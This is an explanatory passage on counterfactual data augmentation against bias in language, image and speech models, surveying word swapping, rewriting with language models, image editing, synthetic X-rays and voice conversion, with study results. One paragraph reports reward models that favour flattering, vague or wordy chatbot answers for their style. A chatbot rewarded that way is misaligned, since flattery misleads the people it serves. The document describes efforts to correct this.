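The grammar rules change the supervisor's sex but not the applicant's, so the training data then contains two successful references for a woman and none for a man. If the firm had rejected Sarah, the copy would have added a second rejected woman. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out this flaw in *It's All in the Name*, using a sentence about a powerful executive called Tom. Copying that sentence without changing "he" strengthens the link between men and executives.

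"It's All in the Name: Mitigating Gender Bias with Name-Based Counterfactual Data Substitution" swaps first names as well as gendered words. It takes the 2,500 most frequent names for each sex from United States Social Security records and pairs them by how common each name is and how strongly it belongs to one sex. Matching on frequency alone could pair John with Taylor, which both sexes use, so the swap would often change nothing. Matching on sex alone could pair James with a rare name such as Sybil, which would then appear mostly in contexts written about men and become a new marker for them. Name-recognition software keeps the program from changing "rose" or "mark" when they are ordinary words.

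### Keeping, replacing or mixing the originals

The developer can keep the original texts alongside the swapped ones or discard them. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, a software package for reducing bias in language models, call these the two-sided and one-sided versions. As a compromise, Hall Maudslay and colleagues propose swapping each document with probability one half and keeping only the result. The table shows what each version does to 100 sentences about engineers, each from a different document.

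| Training text | Sentences | With "he" | With "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Two-sided | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| One-sided | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Half swapped at random | 100 | About 50 | About 50 |

One-sided swapping reverses the association instead of removing it. That may help correct a model that has already learned the original pattern from other text, but it can overshoot. Two-sided swapping balances the pronouns exactly, but it can double the amount of text, and it makes almost every word occur an even number of times, which never happens in natural writing. Swapping half the documents avoids both problems, and because each document is swapped as a whole, each person's sex stays consistent between sentences.

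### Early results with word swapping

Lu and colleagues tested their method on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. They gave models pairs of sentences, such as "The doctor ran because he was late" and the same sentence with "she", and compared how strongly each model linked the doctor to each pronoun. Their bias score is the average size of that difference over dozens of occupations. For one system, swapping cut the score from 3.00 to 1.03, while accuracy hardly changed (67.2 to 67.4 out of 100). For another, the score fell from 2.95 to 0.93, and accuracy again stayed almost the same.

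The test sentences differ by the same swap used in the training text, so a large improvement was likely. The improvement shows that the models learned what the copies were meant to teach about pronouns and jobs, but it is little evidence about other forms of bias.

Results from both teams support the criticism of the rule about named people. Lu and colleagues found that, in a small language model, swapping with the grammar rules cut the bias score from 0.054 to 0.029, while swapping every listed word cut it to 0.008. Hall Maudslay and colleagues studied word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. They measured how much more strongly male words than female words were associated with mathematics rather than art. In embeddings trained on news text, this effect was 1.32 without correction, 0.67 after plain swapping and 1.16 with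 the grammar rules. When they swapped names too, it was −0.49, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias.

On Wikipedia, the names method was weaker, reducing the same effect only from 1.64 to 1.06. Words such as "football" and "business" are not gendered, but they can end up close together because both often appear near male words. Plain swapping left such groups largely intact, but swapping names as well roughly halved how much the words clustered by gender.

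### When the copy is nonsense or false

Swapping gendered words can make a sentence ungrammatical or nonsensical. The list used by Lu and colleagues pairs "bachelor" with "spinster" and "manager" with "manageress", so it would change "He has a bachelor of science degree and reported to the plant manager" to "She has a spinster of science degree and reported to the plant manageress". The sample list in *FairLangProc* pairs "his" with "hers", which would turn "his team" into "hers team". *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) repeats an older example in which a woman's hot flashes during menopause become a man's.

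Swapping gendered words can produce a fluent sentence that is false, which is harder to spot than nonsense. If a job reference contains "She was the first woman to run the plant", the swapped copy contains "He was the first man to run the plant", which is untrue and no longer describes an achievement. If the firm hired her partly because of that achievement, the original label may not suit the copy. Leaving the sentence out of the copy would be safer than swapping it, but the phrase "first woman" would then still appear only in women's references.

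How much a falsehood matters depends on the model's purpose. A classifier that sorts references doesn't need the plant's history, but training a question-answering model on altered history could make its answers less accurate. A developer can reduce this risk by swapping terms only in the text used for a particular decision and leaving general reference material unchanged.

### Training a model to rewrite text

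Tokpo and Calders (2023) observe that swapping words using a dictionary can produce ungrammatical sentences and misses words outside the dictionary. They propose a model that rewrites whole sentences, and note that a lack of good paired examples of original and rewritten text has held this approach back. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, collected such examples by paying 524 workers over five months to rewrite 98,583 passages from books, Wikipedia and other sources. Each rewrite changed one person's gender, race or age and as little else as possible.

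The team then trained a model with 406 million parameters on these pairs. It receives a passage, one word that refers to a person, and a target such as "man", "non-binary" or "Asian", and produces the altered passage. For a sentence where a woman kisses her friend's cheek before sliding in next to her, a standard word-swapping tool produced "him friends cheek" and changed the friend's sex too. The trained model produced "his friends cheek" and left the friend female. On test passages, the model's output differed from the human versions by an average of 5.2 words, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for two word-swapping tools.

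Fluent rewrites can still contain false facts. The workers and the model both turned Queen Victoria into "King Victor". Four experts checked 300 of the workers' passages, and Qian and colleagues estimate from this that 5.7% of the data changes a fact in a way that might offend. They argue that researchers need not copy the world exactly and may imagine a different past, but warn against applying the method blindly to every task.

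Qian and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of the language model RoBERTa from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text altered by their rewriting model. They replaced passages instead of adding copies, so the amount of text stayed the same. The results below are for 16 gigabytes of text.

| Bias test | No bias | Ordinary text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias: share of comparisons in which sentences about two groups are unequally likely | 0 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
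| Association tests: share that find significant bias | 0% | 53.1% | 34.4% |
| CrowS-Pairs: share of sentence pairs in which the model favours the stereotype | 50 | 54.3 | 56.2 |

HolisticBias and the association tests improved, while CrowS-Pairs got slightly worse. The CrowS-Pairs score for age changed most, from 49.4 to 60.9. With only 3 gigabytes of text, rewriting again improved HolisticBias and the association tests, while CrowS-Pairs barely changed. Whether the method worked therefore depends on which test a researcher uses.

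In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on rewritten versions of standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. These models were as accurate as models fine-tuned on the original text and showed less demographic bias. The team measured this bias as the share of a model's predictions that change when the rewriting model alters the test passage. Fine-tuning on the rewriting model's output trains a model to ignore those same changes, so this result, too, is partly a check that the training took effect.

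### Replicating the results with small models

Training a language model from scratch takes a lot of computing, which is one reason few researchers have repeated the 2022 experiment. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used a much smaller model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 13. Each run took about 30 hours of graphics processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a widely used older language model. They first checked that the small model responded to several other corrections in much the same way as BERT.

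In their training text, male words were twice as common as female ones (2.07% of words against 1.03%). They compared several versions of this text, including:

- **Two-sided word swapping.** They added a swapped copy of each sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the text 59% longer.
- **Plain duplication.** They added the same number of randomly chosen sentences without changing them.
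- **Learned rewriting.** They used the approach of Qian and colleagues to change references to gender and race at random.

Word swapping stopped the model's bias from growing steadily during training. It slowed the learning of grammar at first, but the model nearly caught up. Duplicating the text without swapping words slowed learning just as much but barely reduced bias, so the repetition caused the slowdown and the swaps reduced the bias. Learned rewriting reduced bias more than word swapping and slightly improved the model's language ability.

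The rewritten text changed race as well as gender, while the swapped text changed only gender, and the bias tests covered several kinds of stereotype. Rewriting may therefore have reduced bias more because it changed more attributes, rather than because its sentences were better. Trhlik and colleagues suggest both explanations. Half of their bias measure is CrowS-Pairs, the test on which rewriting did not help in the 2022 study, so the two studies agree on the general direction but not on every test.

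### Rewriting with a large language model

A developer no longer needs to collect thousands of human examples, because a general-purpose language model can follow a written instruction to change a passage. Karri, Mallireddy and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, used GPT-4 in this way. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model to rewrite a sentence for the other group, preserve the label, change only names, pronouns and similar markers, avoid stereotypes and add no facts. Do this twice for each sentence to get some variety.
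2. Discard outputs that are empty, ungrammatical, much too long or nearly identical to others.
3. Check that the sentence now refers to the intended group, using its words or a classifier that is at least 75% confident.
4. Check the label. If the label depends on certain words, they must still be present. Otherwise, a classifier must assign the original label with at least 75% confidence.
5. Screen for toxic or stereotyped language, and have people review about 5% of the accepted sentences.

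In a hiring system, the label check can discard the copies the developer most needs. If the classifier that does the checking learned from the firm's past decisions, it may give a hired man's reference a lower score once the reference describes a woman, and so reject the copies that contradict the managers' prejudice. A better check for references is whether the copy reports the same duties, skills and results as the original, which people or a separate model can judge without seeing the hiring decision.

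The study's examples show what rewriting can and can't fix. "He mans the grill" becomes "She tends the grill", where a word swap would have left "mans". A sentence about bridesmaids helping a bride with her wedding dress becomes one about a groom with groomsmen and a tie. However, a sentence about an obstetrician advising a woman in her third trimester is still about a pregnant woman after rewriting. That is sensible, but the copy provides no male counterpart.

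Karri and colleagues tested the method on a simple task, deciding whether a sentence mentions cash.

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Sentences about men | Sentences about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7% | 98.6% | 91.3% |
| With word swapping | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| With GPT-4 rewriting | 99.1% | 98.1% | 100% |

Word swapping narrowed the gap in accuracy from about 7 points to 0.7, and rewriting narrowed it to 1.9 while making the classifier more accurate. These results are weak evidence for hiring or lending because the classifier was a simple one based on word counts, and the right answer depended on a word that GPT-4 was told to keep. In the description of the method, the test sentences are chosen before any rewriting, but in the description of the experiment, each dataset, including the augmented one, is split 70/30. If the split came after the rewriting, the test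 set could have included near-copies of training sentences.

Developers have used the same approach against biases unrelated to people's groups. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training and can learn to favour answers for their style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote rejected answers to add length, vagueness or jargon, kept them labelled as worse, and trained reward models further on these examples. The models' disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but it rose slightly for list formatting and flattery, where the correction went too far.

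### From bias tests to real tasks

Most of these studies score models on how they rate stereotyped sentences, but Trhlik and colleagues cite earlier research that found only a limited correlation between such scores and bias in the tasks people use models for. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, measured both the sentence ratings and bias in such tasks. They swapped the gendered words in news commentary and had Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, rephrase the results with more context. They then measured how uncertain the smaller model they wanted to correct was about each sentence's meaning, dropped the 30% of sentences with the highest uncertainty, and trained the model on the rest.

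The table shows their results for BERT. On both bias tests, 50 means no preference for stereotypes. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one, so random guessing would score about 50.

| Correction | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 58.0 | 79.9 |
| Word swapping | 58.6 | 55.0 | 68.4 |
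| Swapping, rephrasing and filtering | 57.8 | 53.4 | 78.7 |
| Removing gender from the model's internal representations | 49.2 | 55.7 | 50.3 |

The clearest advantage of rephrasing is that it avoided most of the damage that word swapping did to the model's language ability. The reductions in bias were modest. The last row shows a weakness in the tests: the method with the nearly perfect StereoSet score left a model that could hardly distinguish sense from nonsense. A model that chooses at random can get such a score because it shows no preference for stereotypes.

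Parihar and colleagues also trained the corrected models to predict people's occupations from short biographies, the closest of their tasks to screening job applicants, and measured the equal opportunity gap between men and women. Rephrasing had done better than plain swapping on the stereotype tests, but it showed no advantage here, for BERT or for GPT-2, an early text generator. One likely reason is that the models learned the task from real biographies, whose patterns the earlier correction had not changed. A firm that wants fairer screening should therefore swap the gendered words in the references and CVs it trains on, rather than rely on a language model that someone else has corrected.

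The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and firms increasingly use large chat models to screen job applications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 such models with pairs of applications that differed in the applicant's apparent race or gender, using over 24,000 paired postings for each model. OpenAI's models favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no racial gap by 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gender gap.

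This is good news about some recent models, but it isn't evidence that augmentation works, because the audit compares finished products and the companies changed many things between versions. To measure the effect of augmentation, a researcher would have to train the same chat model with and without rewritten text and audit both in the same way. Lending would need its own audit, since a model that treats job applicants evenly may still treat borrowers unevenly. Until someone has that evidence, a firm has more reason to audit the chat model it uses than to trust that balanced training text has made it fair.

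### What rewriting leaves in place

Swapping changes explicit references to a group, but the rest of the text can still reveal the group. Suppose the firm's managers describe good female employees as "warm" and good male ones as "brilliant". After two-sided swapping, the training data also includes warm men and brilliant women, so the pronoun no longer matters. But if the firm hired "brilliant" people more often, the model will still favor a word that managers mostly use for men. Qian and colleagues leave words like "doctor" and "pink" unchanged to break their association with one gender. This works when the word is irrelevant to the decision or a fair basis for it, but not when prejudice influences whom people describe with the word.

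Suppose every woman's reference mentions the women's sports league and no man's mentions a league. Swapping turns "women's league" into "men's league" in the copies, so "women's league" still occurs only in references written about real women, and qualified women still score 0.63. If every man's reference mentioned a men's league, swapping would mix the two groups completely and all qualified people would score 0.75. A word list therefore works well for cues that appear in matching forms in both groups' references, but poorly for cues that only one group has.

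Gender is the easiest attribute to swap in English because pronouns are so common. About 70% of the rewritten passages that Qian and colleagues collected changed gender, and under 15% changed race. Word lists often omit "Black" and "white" because these words usually describe colours, and non-binary "they" because the word is usually plural. When the rewriting model did change race, it left the surrounding text untouched. For example, it made a Scottish knight at the medieval Battle of Bannockburn Black but changed nothing else, so the passage does not show how being Black might have affected the knight's life. Li and colleagues studied tweets written in African American English, where the dialect would reveal the writer's likely race even if a program changed every name.

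Social class is even harder to change in text because it has no pronouns and few words that name it directly. It shows in schools, addresses, unpaid internships and hobbies. Referees mention many of these as evidence of ability, so a program that rewrote them would change the applicant's record, and the label originally assigned to the text might no longer be right.

Changing gender references is harder in languages with more grammatical gender, because changing one noun can require changing the adjectives and verbs around it. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a method that re-inflects sentences automatically, but the method analyses each word separately, so it cannot handle sentences in which several expressions refer to the same person, as they often do in job references.

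## Generating images and speech with a different protected attribute

A program can find "she" in a job reference and replace it, but no single part of a face or voice marks the person's sex. The signs include the shape of the jaw, the texture of the skin and the pitch of the voice across a whole sentence. To change the protected attribute, a developer needs software that generates new pixels or sound. The results can be convincing, but the software often also changes other features of the image or recording.

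### How an image classifier uses sex as a shortcut

An image classifier learns any visual pattern that helps it predict the label. If most of the blond people in its training photographs are women, it will use signs of being a woman alongside hair colour to predict "blond", and will miss some blond men.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, tested an ordinary classifier for blond hair on CelebA, a widely used set of celebrity photographs. They used image-editing software to change features such as facial hair and jawline while leaving hair colour alone. The edits changed the classifier's prediction for 10.3% of the faces. Its error rates for men and women differed by up to 47 percentage points.

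Classifiers often use sex as a shortcut because it is easy to learn. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2021), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, cite earlier research showing that a correlated attribute distorts a classifier only if it is easier to learn than the target. When they compared CelebA's attributes, only wearing glasses and wearing a hat were easier to learn than gender, and only four attributes were harder to learn than being young.

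### Moving an image within a generator's internal space

Ramaswamy and colleagues generate pairs of faces that differ in gender but share the target attribute, such as wearing a hat:

1. Train a GAN on the real, biased photographs. Its generator turns a list of 512 random numbers, called a latent vector, into a face.
2. Generate 10,000 faces and use ordinary classifiers to label each one for gender and for the target.
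3. Find two directions in the space of latent vectors, one that makes a face more likely to be labelled male and one that makes a hat more likely.
4. For each new latent vector, calculate a partner with the opposite gender score and the same hat score.
5. Generate both faces, give them both the label that the classifier assigns to the first, and add them to the real photographs.

Step 4 is needed because the two directions overlap. If most people with hats in the data are men, moving a face towards "male" also tends to add a hat. Let $w_g$ and $w_t$ be the gender and target directions, each of length 1, and let $b_g$ be a constant that sets the gender score to zero at the boundary. The partner of the latent vector $z$ is

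$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{w_g \cdot z + b_g}{1-(w_g \cdot w_t)^2}\,\big(w_g - (w_g \cdot w_t)\,w_t\big)$$

The final bracket is the gender direction with its hat component removed. Suppose the latent vector has only two numbers, the gender direction is (1, 0), the hat direction is (0.6, 0.8) and $b_g$ is zero. The vector (1, 1) then has a gender score of 1 and a hat score of 1.4. Changing the sign of its first number gives (−1, 1), whose hat score is only 0.2, so the hat would probably disappear. The formula instead gives (−1, 2.5), which reverses the gender score and keeps the hat score at 1.4.

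The researchers trained classifiers on 162,770 real photographs and 160,000 generated pairs. For 14 attributes that annotators had labelled consistently for both genders, such as smiling, the average equal opportunity gap fell from 16.7 to 13.9 percentage points. Average precision, a measure of accuracy, fell from 83.9 to 83.0. Each gap has a margin of error of about five points, so the improvement is uncertain.

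Both faces of each pair are essential. When the researchers added only the first face, the gap on the validation data was 19.7 points, compared with 16.1 for full pairs. Adding only the first face was also worse than adding no generated faces. The extra faces had the same bias as the photographs that the generator learned from.

The method was weakest where the data was most imbalanced. For attributes with low or moderate imbalance between genders, it left a gap of 6.0 points, compared with 7.0 for another method that trains a separate classifier for each gender and combines them. For highly imbalanced attributes, it left a gap of 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for the other method. One possible reason is that the generator was trained on few examples of the rare combinations it has to produce. Across all these attributes, reweighting left a smaller gap than the generated pairs did, 5.7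 points compared with 16.7. But it overcorrected, reversing the bias, and its average precision was about two points lower.

### When the edit leaves a correlated feature unchanged

Even when the edits are good, a classifier can still perform unequally across groups. Jung and colleagues edited the training photographs with a diffusion model that follows written instructions, then added the edited copies to the training data with their original labels. They also tried penalising the classifier whenever it treats a photograph and its edited copy differently. The table shows results for two sets of face photographs, CelebA, where the classifier predicted blond hair, and LFW, where it predicted smiling. The group gap is the difference between men and women in true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever is larger.

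| Training | CelebA: answers changed by the edit | CelebA: group gap | LFW: answers changed by the edit | LFW: group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 | 18.1% | 7.7 |
| With edited copies | 4.7% | 44.7 | 12.2% | 7.9 |
| Penalty for different answers | 2.5% | 51.0 | 9.2% | 8.7 |

Both methods made the classifier less sensitive to the edit, but the group gap either grew or stayed about the same. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features like hair length. Long hair is more common among women, but a jawline or a beard does not cause it, so a faithful edit leaves it unchanged. The classifier can stop using the jawline and still use hair length. Similarly, when a developer flips only the sex column in the firm's records, the league column stays the same and a model can still use it. Jung and colleagues prove that the remaining gap can be as large as the classifier's dependence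 on such features allows. They then reduced that dependence by training the new classifier to partly imitate an ordinary one, which they found relied less on hair length, and this improved both measures.

### Repainting the person in a scene

In photographs of everyday scenes, a classifier can infer sex from the surroundings, for instance by associating ties or skateboards with men. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, keep the scene and replace the person:

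1. Mask the largest person in the photograph, and the second largest if that person also takes up a lot of space.
2. Take the photograph's caption and write one version with "man" and one with "woman".
3. Use a diffusion model to fill the masked area according to each caption, 30 times for each.
4. Score every result on how well it matches the caption, whether an object detector finds the same objects as in the original, and how close the colours are when both pictures are shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels.
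5. Rank the results on each score and keep the one with the best combined rank.

The developer can keep the real photographs and add a version of each with a repainted person of the opposite sex, or replace each real photograph with two versions, one with a repainted man and one with a repainted woman. Replacement avoids altering a real person's appearance without their consent.

Hirota and colleagues tested both options on 28,487 training and 13,487 test photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned scenes. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a network that recognised 51 kinds of object. Imbalance measures how lopsided the network's guesses about sex were when the researchers hid the people in the test photographs, and an unbiased model would score 1. Leakage measures how much more the model's predicted objects reveal about a person's sex than the true objects do, and should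 be 0.

| Training data | Average precision | Imbalance with people hidden | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Real and repainted | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Repainted only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Duplicating real photographs until each object appeared equally often with men and women left an imbalance of 3.8 and reduced average precision to 62.6. Duplication balances only labelled objects, while repainting keeps the whole background.

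Models trained on the mixture of real and repainted photographs did worse than those trained on repainted photographs alone, and the researchers suspected that the models had learned to detect the repainting. To test this, they repainted one random body part in each test photograph, regardless of the person's sex, and compared the ratio of men to women in the model's predictions before and after. The true ratio was 2.3. A ResNet-50 trained on the mixture predicted 3.7 men per woman on the original photographs but only 1.5 on the altered ones. With only repainted training data, the ratio barely changed, from 1.9 to 1.8. Another network trained on the mixture went from 3.2 to 0.6.

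This is probably because COCO shows more men than women, and the mixture pairs each photograph of a man with a copy repainted to show a woman. If the training data has the same 2.3 to 1 ratio as the test data, about 70% of the repainted people are women, compared with 30% of the real ones, so traces of repainting are evidence that the person is a woman.

### Why mixing real and generated examples can undo the correction

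The same problem can affect hiring. Suppose the firm's records are interview videos and the developer fully balances the group-label cells by adding generated videos. Women and men then have the same hiring rate in the training data, but all the generated women are labeled as hired, compared with only 30% of the real women. A model that can tell generated videos from real ones can learn these separate rates and still give real women an average score of 0.30 and real men 0.60. Every new applicant is real, so the balancing would not narrow the gap in their scores.

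Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that this risk is general. If the real data is biased and generated images differ detectably from real ones, no mixture of the two can make the label independent of the combination of group and image source. They therefore train the classifier first on a balanced set of generated images and then on real photographs alone. The classifier can relearn the bias from the real photographs, so the method works best with another correction, such as reweighting, in the second stage.

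They tested this on two sets of faces and one of animals, at several levels of bias. Its accuracy for the worst-served group matched or beat that of the mixtures throughout, and was more than 10% better on one set of faces when 95% of each class came from the majority group. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, a 2026 study from the Indian Institute of Science, used the same two stages but first adapted the image generator to each dataset. Its method did about as well as methods that change only the training algorithm when the imbalance was ordinary, and much better when it was severe.

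### Generating chest X-rays from a causal diagram

Medical images add a further difficulty because sex, age and disease are related, so changing one means deciding what else should change with it. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) compares three ways of deciding this, using about 187,000 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. The task is to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The paper's causal diagram has arrows from age to effusion and from both to lung volume, but none to or from sex.

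They made a biased training set in which most men were healthy and most women had an effusion, or in the extreme case all of them. They then added one generated X-ray for each real one, with the proportions reversed. This did not require changing anyone's sex, because turning a sick woman's X-ray into a healthy woman's fills the same gap in the data:

1. Encode the X-ray as a latent vector, and estimate any missing values such as age.
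2. Set the disease to the desired value.
3. Decide the other values. Deterministic conditioning keeps them all as they were. Undirected conditioning redraws every related value to suit the new disease status. Causal conditioning changes only what lies downstream of disease, which here means lung volume.
4. Decode the latent vector and the new values into an X-ray.

The researchers also generated entirely new X-rays by drawing a random latent vector and a set of values under the same three rules.

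On CheXpert, ranking accuracy averaged over different levels of bias and amounts of labelled data was 78.9% without augmentation, 79.8% with deterministic edits, 81.5% with undirected edits and 81.7% with causal edits. Augmentation hardly helped when all the men were healthy and all the women sick. In that case, ranking accuracy was 50.3% without augmentation and 52.7% with causal edits, barely above guessing, because the generator's training data contained no healthy women.

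Undirected and causal conditioning differed mainly in their effect on age. Changing the disease in a test X-ray shifted the patient's apparent age by an average of 9.7 years with undirected conditioning, 3.8 with causal and 3.5 with deterministic.

They then tested the disease classifiers on MIMIC, a set of X-rays from another hospital. The classifiers had been trained on biased CheXpert data in which only 10% of the images had labels. The age gap is the highest ranking accuracy among five age groups minus the lowest.

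| Added X-rays | Ranking accuracy | Gap by sex | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.873 | 0.021 | 0.087 |
| Edited, deterministic | 0.891 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| Edited, undirected | 0.894 | 0.020 | 0.077 |
| Edited, causal | 0.897 | 0.019 | 0.067 |
| New, deterministic | 0.892 | 0.019 | 0.055 |
| New, undirected | 0.890 | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| New, causal | 0.892 | 0.020 | 0.052 |

Every method improved accuracy at the new hospital. The researchers had set out to correct the gap by sex, which was small to begin with and narrowed slightly with every method. The gap by age also narrowed, though it narrowed least with undirected conditioning.

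Balancing disease between men and women does not necessarily balance it across ages. Suppose half of each sex now has an effusion, but the sick patients are mostly around 70 and the healthy ones around 40. Sex no longer predicts disease, but age predicts it very well, so a classifier can use signs of ageing instead of signs of fluid. Undirected conditioning tends to create this link between age and disease. When it turns a sick patient healthy, it also samples an age typical of healthy people, so the generated images contain young healthy patients and old sick ones.

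A causal diagram is not clearly worth the effort here. Deterministic conditioning needs no diagram and produced age gaps close to those of causal conditioning. The diagram can also be wrong, and on a set of coloured handwritten digits where the researchers knew the true causes, reversing the arrows made causal conditioning perform only as well as the worse of the two alternatives in each test.

### Shifting pitch and converting accents

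Speech recognition software often makes more mistakes for women, people with non-native accents and speakers of less prestigious dialects. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that commercial software transcribes second-language speakers less accurately in recorded interviews, which matters to employers who score these interviews automatically. They also explain that speech is hard to edit because words, accent, emotion and identity overlap in one continuous signal, so removing one can damage the others.

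The simplest edit changes the pitch of a voice. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *No Pitch Left Behind*, altered recordings of TED talks, about 70% of them by men. To make a man's voice sound like a woman's, their program does the following:

1. Measure the median pitch of the recording, say 125 Hz.
2. Draw a new median from a range typical of women, centred on 250 Hz.
3. Multiply the pitch throughout by the ratio of the two, here 2, which keeps the rise and fall of the sentence.
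4. Raise the formants, the resonances that depend on the length of the vocal tract, by 20%, and restore the original duration.

In the version that worked best, the program shifted the pitch of a random half of the recordings in each round of training, moving each towards a male or female range with equal probability. On a test set of 12 talks, the word error rate, which is the number of mistakes per 100 words spoken, fell from 8.7 to 8.1 for women and stayed at 6.6 for men, so the gap narrowed. On a set of 27 talks, it fell from 8.5 to 7.7 for women and from 10.8 to 10.5 for men. The software had already made fewer mistakes on the women in that set, so the gap widened even though both groups benefited. When the program shifted pitch only within the range of the speaker's own sex, nearly all the gains disappeared.

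Changing a speaker's accent means changing more than pitch. In *Synthetic Cross-accent Data Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Klumpp, Chitkara and colleagues (2023) trained a voice conversion model that separates a speaker's voice and rhythm from the words and their pronunciation, then rebuilds the recording with a different accent. They converted American speech into seven accents, including Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin. The converted speech made up 20% of the training data for two recognisers, one trained from scratch and one already trained on a large amount of native English speech. The table gives word error rates, including for European accents, most of which the augmentation did not cover.

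| Recogniser | Converted speech added | Arabic | Hindi | Mandarin | European |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | None | 24.7 | 23.5 | 33.9 | 37.9 |
| From scratch | Mandarin only | 24.9 | 23.5 | 32.7 | 38.9 |
| From scratch | All seven accents | 23.4 | 22.4 | 32.2 | 37.6 |
| Pretrained | None | 26.9 | 26.9 | 34.2 | 43.4 |
| Pretrained | All seven accents | 29.4 | 28.0 | 37.3 | 43.1 |

For the recogniser trained from scratch, adding an accent improved results on that accent by one or two points. Adding Arabic, Hindi or Mandarin alone made the European results slightly worse, and adding all seven accents left them almost unchanged. The pretrained recogniser got worse on all three accents that the augmentation was meant to help. A firm that augments its data with a few accents therefore has no reason to expect better results on other accents.

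Better recognition of an accent doesn't show that the generated training speech captured it. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*, Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the sounds of American sentences to imitate Indian or Korean pronunciation. As a control, they replaced the same share of sounds at random. The resulting speech was often unintelligible but gave most of the benefit, which suggests that the recogniser improved mainly from training on varied pronunciation.

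Generated speech helped when real speech was very scarce. With three real recordings of Indian English, adding 500 generated ones cut the word error rate from 19.5 to 16.8. With more than about eight real recordings, the recogniser did better without the generated speech. For Korean English, that threshold was about 25. Collecting a small set of real recordings is thus often more worthwhile than generating a large one.

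### Checking what the edit changed

People can check whether an edit changed more than it should by comparing samples with the originals. Hirota and colleagues had workers do this for 300 photographs. Without filters, the workers judged the objects near the person to be similar in only 9% of cases. With all three filters, this rose to 57%, but skin tone still matched in only 29%. A developer who meant to change only sex would therefore often change apparent skin tone too.

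Jung and colleagues had five people review each edited test face and kept only 230 of 720 for CelebA and 144 of 632 for LFW. The editing software tended to remove make-up when it changed a woman's face, and the reviewers allowed this because rejecting those faces would have left too few. The copies used for training had no such review, so they were probably worse.

Software that was not trained on the generated data can check larger samples. A separate model can estimate age before and after an edit to an X-ray, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. For speech, an independent recogniser can transcribe the altered recordings. Halychanskyi and colleagues found that a recogniser wrongly transcribed 34% of the words in their imitation of Korean English, against 14% in real Korean-accented speech. These checks cover only the attributes that someone thought to measure, so the developer should list the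 likely side effects first.

To check whether a model recognises generated examples, a developer can use Hirota and colleagues' body-part test on photographs. A more general test is to pass real test examples through the generator without changing any attribute, for instance by encoding and decoding an X-ray with its original values, or by raising a voice's pitch and lowering it again. If the model's predictions change much, it is responding to traces the generator leaves. The developer can then process every training example in the same way, whatever its group and label, or train on generated and real data in separate stages.

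Developers who use synthetic voices to measure bias need to check the results against real speech. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) made this check for gaps between groups in models that interpret audio. Across 40 combinations of model and group, gaps measured with synthetic voices had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those measured on real recordings. All the synthetic voices came from one speech generator, so its quirks could still have produced the gaps, though the correlation makes this less likely.

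## Testing whether the augmentation worked

Even well-made synthetic records can leave a model's decisions about real people unchanged, so the developer has to test the trained model. A balanced training set is poor evidence that the augmentation worked because, as the firm's flipped copies showed, the gap in the data can shrink much faster than the gap in the model's scores. The size of the gap in the original records does not determine the model's bias either. In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020), several algorithms trained on the Adult data clearly increased the bias between men and women, while the bias by ethnic origin was not severe.

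### A procedure for the test

1. Split the real records into a training part and a test part before augmenting anything. Keep each group-label cell in the same proportion in both, and fit every generator on the training part alone.
2. Cut a validation part out of the training records and use it to choose how many records to add. Leave the test part alone until that choice is final.
3. Train the augmented model and some simple rivals with the same learning algorithm. The rivals should include a model trained on the unaltered records, one without the protected column, one with reweighed records, and the original model with a separate cut-off for each group.
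4. Let each model decide in the way the firm will use it, with the same cut-off or the same number of posts.
5. For every group and every combination of groups, report the number of people, the acceptance rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Calculate the gaps afterwards.
6. Repeat everything with new random splits, perhaps 20 times, and report how much the results vary.
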